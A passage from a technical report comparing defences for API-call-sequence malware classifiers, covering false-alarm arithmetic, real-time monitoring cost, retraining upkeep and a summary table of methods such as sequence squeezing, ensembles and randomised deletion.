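| Subsequence ensemble | 8,400 | 14.6% | 51% | 9.2% |

If $\pi$ is the share of programs that are malware, $m$ the miss rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)F}$$

On the balanced test set, 99% of the undefended classifier's alarms are real. If one program in 1,000 were malware, then in a million programs the classifier would catch about 845 of the 1,000 malicious ones and raise almost 8,900 false alarms. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%, a tenth of the measured rate, for half of its alarms to be real.

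If an analyst needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, squeezing adds about 170 hours of work per million benign programs, and the nearest-neighbour method adds about 720. These estimates are rough because the test set is small. Even for the undefended model, the rate could be anywhere from about 5,900 to 13,100 false alarms per million because of sampling error alone.

The main study compared the systems without adjusting them to the same false alarm rate. This matters less than it might, because squeezing and the nearest-neighbour method have more false alarms and more misses than the undefended LSTM, while the ensembles have fewer of both. Adjusting the cut-offs to equalise false alarms should therefore widen the gaps in miss rate rather than reverse them.

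Squeezing misses 1.9 percentage points more unaltered malware, so it lowers the total missed only if attacks are common enough. Against the black-box attack, it breaks even when about 4.5% of malware has been altered by the attack. The nearest-neighbour method breaks even at about 15%. The ensembles have no break-even point because they miss less malware even without an attack.

### Real-time detection

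Rosenberg and colleagues recommend squeezing mainly for detectors that classify calls while a program runs. An average trace of 100,000 calls in two minutes fills a window every 0.17 seconds. Classifying the calls of one such program would use about 0.5% of the assumed processor's capacity with the undefended LSTM, 1% with squeezing and 5% with an ensemble. About 20 equally busy programs would use all of it with the ensemble, so inference time matters much more on a user's computer than after a sandbox run.

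Squeezing can rename each call as it arrives, and signatures need only the latest five calls. The subsequence ensemble has to wait until call 220 or 230, when its last model's first window ends. Randomised deletion can apply its guarantee to the trace recorded so far, but later calls may change the verdict.

Running a slow defence only when a fast model is uncertain would save time, but an attacker could then bypass the defence just by making the fast model confident. The faster OBELISK pipelines have the same weakness.

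Longer monitoring also increases false alarms. The main study's false positive rate applies to two minutes of activity, and an eight-hour working day contains 240 such periods. If errors in different periods were independent, a benign program running all day would have an 88% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The real figure should be lower because a program tends to repeat the same behaviour, but a threshold that works in the sandbox may still be unusable for continuous monitoring.

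### Upkeep

All of these systems need new training data as software changes. In the test of behaviour units on Android apps, average F1 on later years' apps was only slightly higher after training on traces from 2014 (0.729) than on traces from 2013 (0.719). DroidEvolver's voting among a pool of different models didn't prevent the decline either, and its average F1 was 0.604 and 0.615 in the same tests.

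The nearest-neighbour method is the easiest to update, because the defender can add new samples and delete old ones. Updating an ensemble takes nine new training runs. Squeezing needs a new threshold whenever the LSTM changes, because the threshold depends on the LSTM's scores. It also needs new embeddings if programs start using calls differently. Signatures need checking against new benign programs. They also need new adversarial examples after the classifier changes, because its gradients determine which calls a white-box attack inserts. For randomised deletion, the defender retrains the network but keeps the same certificate formula.

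A change to the list of monitored calls is more disruptive. The LSTM has 314 input positions, so it must be modified before it can accept a new call. As a temporary fix, a defender who uses squeezing can easily replace the new call with an existing one that has the same function. Other defenders can temporarily delete the new call from incoming traces, but this loses some information.

A full update requires recording the training programs again, since the old traces do not contain the new call. At two minutes per program, recording 54,000 programs takes 1,800 machine-hours, and recording 360,000 takes 12,000 hours, or 500 days on one machine. This could take more machine time than training any of the models. Defenders who kept only the traces cannot record the programs again.

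When attackers change their methods, signatures and retrained networks need new examples. The other defences can stay as they are, but the defender still has to test them against the new attack. For squeezing, this includes checking whether 157 groups is still a good choice.

### Comparison of all methods

A "pass" in this table is one run of the LSTM, or a comparable network, over a full input. False positive rates come from the main study unless the table cites another source.

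| Method | Training work | Inference work | False positives | Attack examples needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended LSTM | 1 training | 1 pass | 0.89% | No |
| Sequence squeezing | Embeddings, clustering and 2 scores per training sample | 2 passes | 0.99% | Only to choose the number of groups |
| Nearest neighbour | Store the samples | Search costing about 1 pass for 54,000 windows | 1.32% | No |
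| Defense Sequence-GAN | 2 GANs | 400 comparisons, plus generation unless stored | 3.85% | No |
| One-off retraining | Generate examples, then train again | 1 pass | 0.91% | Yes |
| Repeated adversarial training | About 6 times the usual work with 10 attack steps | 1 pass | No figure for API windows | Yes, new ones in each round |
| Call signatures | Generate examples and compare five-call sequences | 1 pass and 136 lookups | 0.89% | Yes |
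| Regular ensemble | 9 trainings | 9 passes | 0.81% | No |
| Subsequence ensemble | 9 trainings | 9 passes | 0.84% | No |
| Behaviour units | Rank candidate units and train a transformer | Match the units, then 1 pass | No comparable figure | No |
| Monotone detector | 1 training with constraints | 1 pass | Depends on the threshold | No |
| Randomised deletion | 1 training on shortened inputs | $N(1-p)$ passes, plus making the copies | Set to 0.5% on program files | No |
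| Interval bounds | At least twice the usual arithmetic | 1 pass for a label, more for a certificate | No figure for malware | No, but needs a list of permitted changes |
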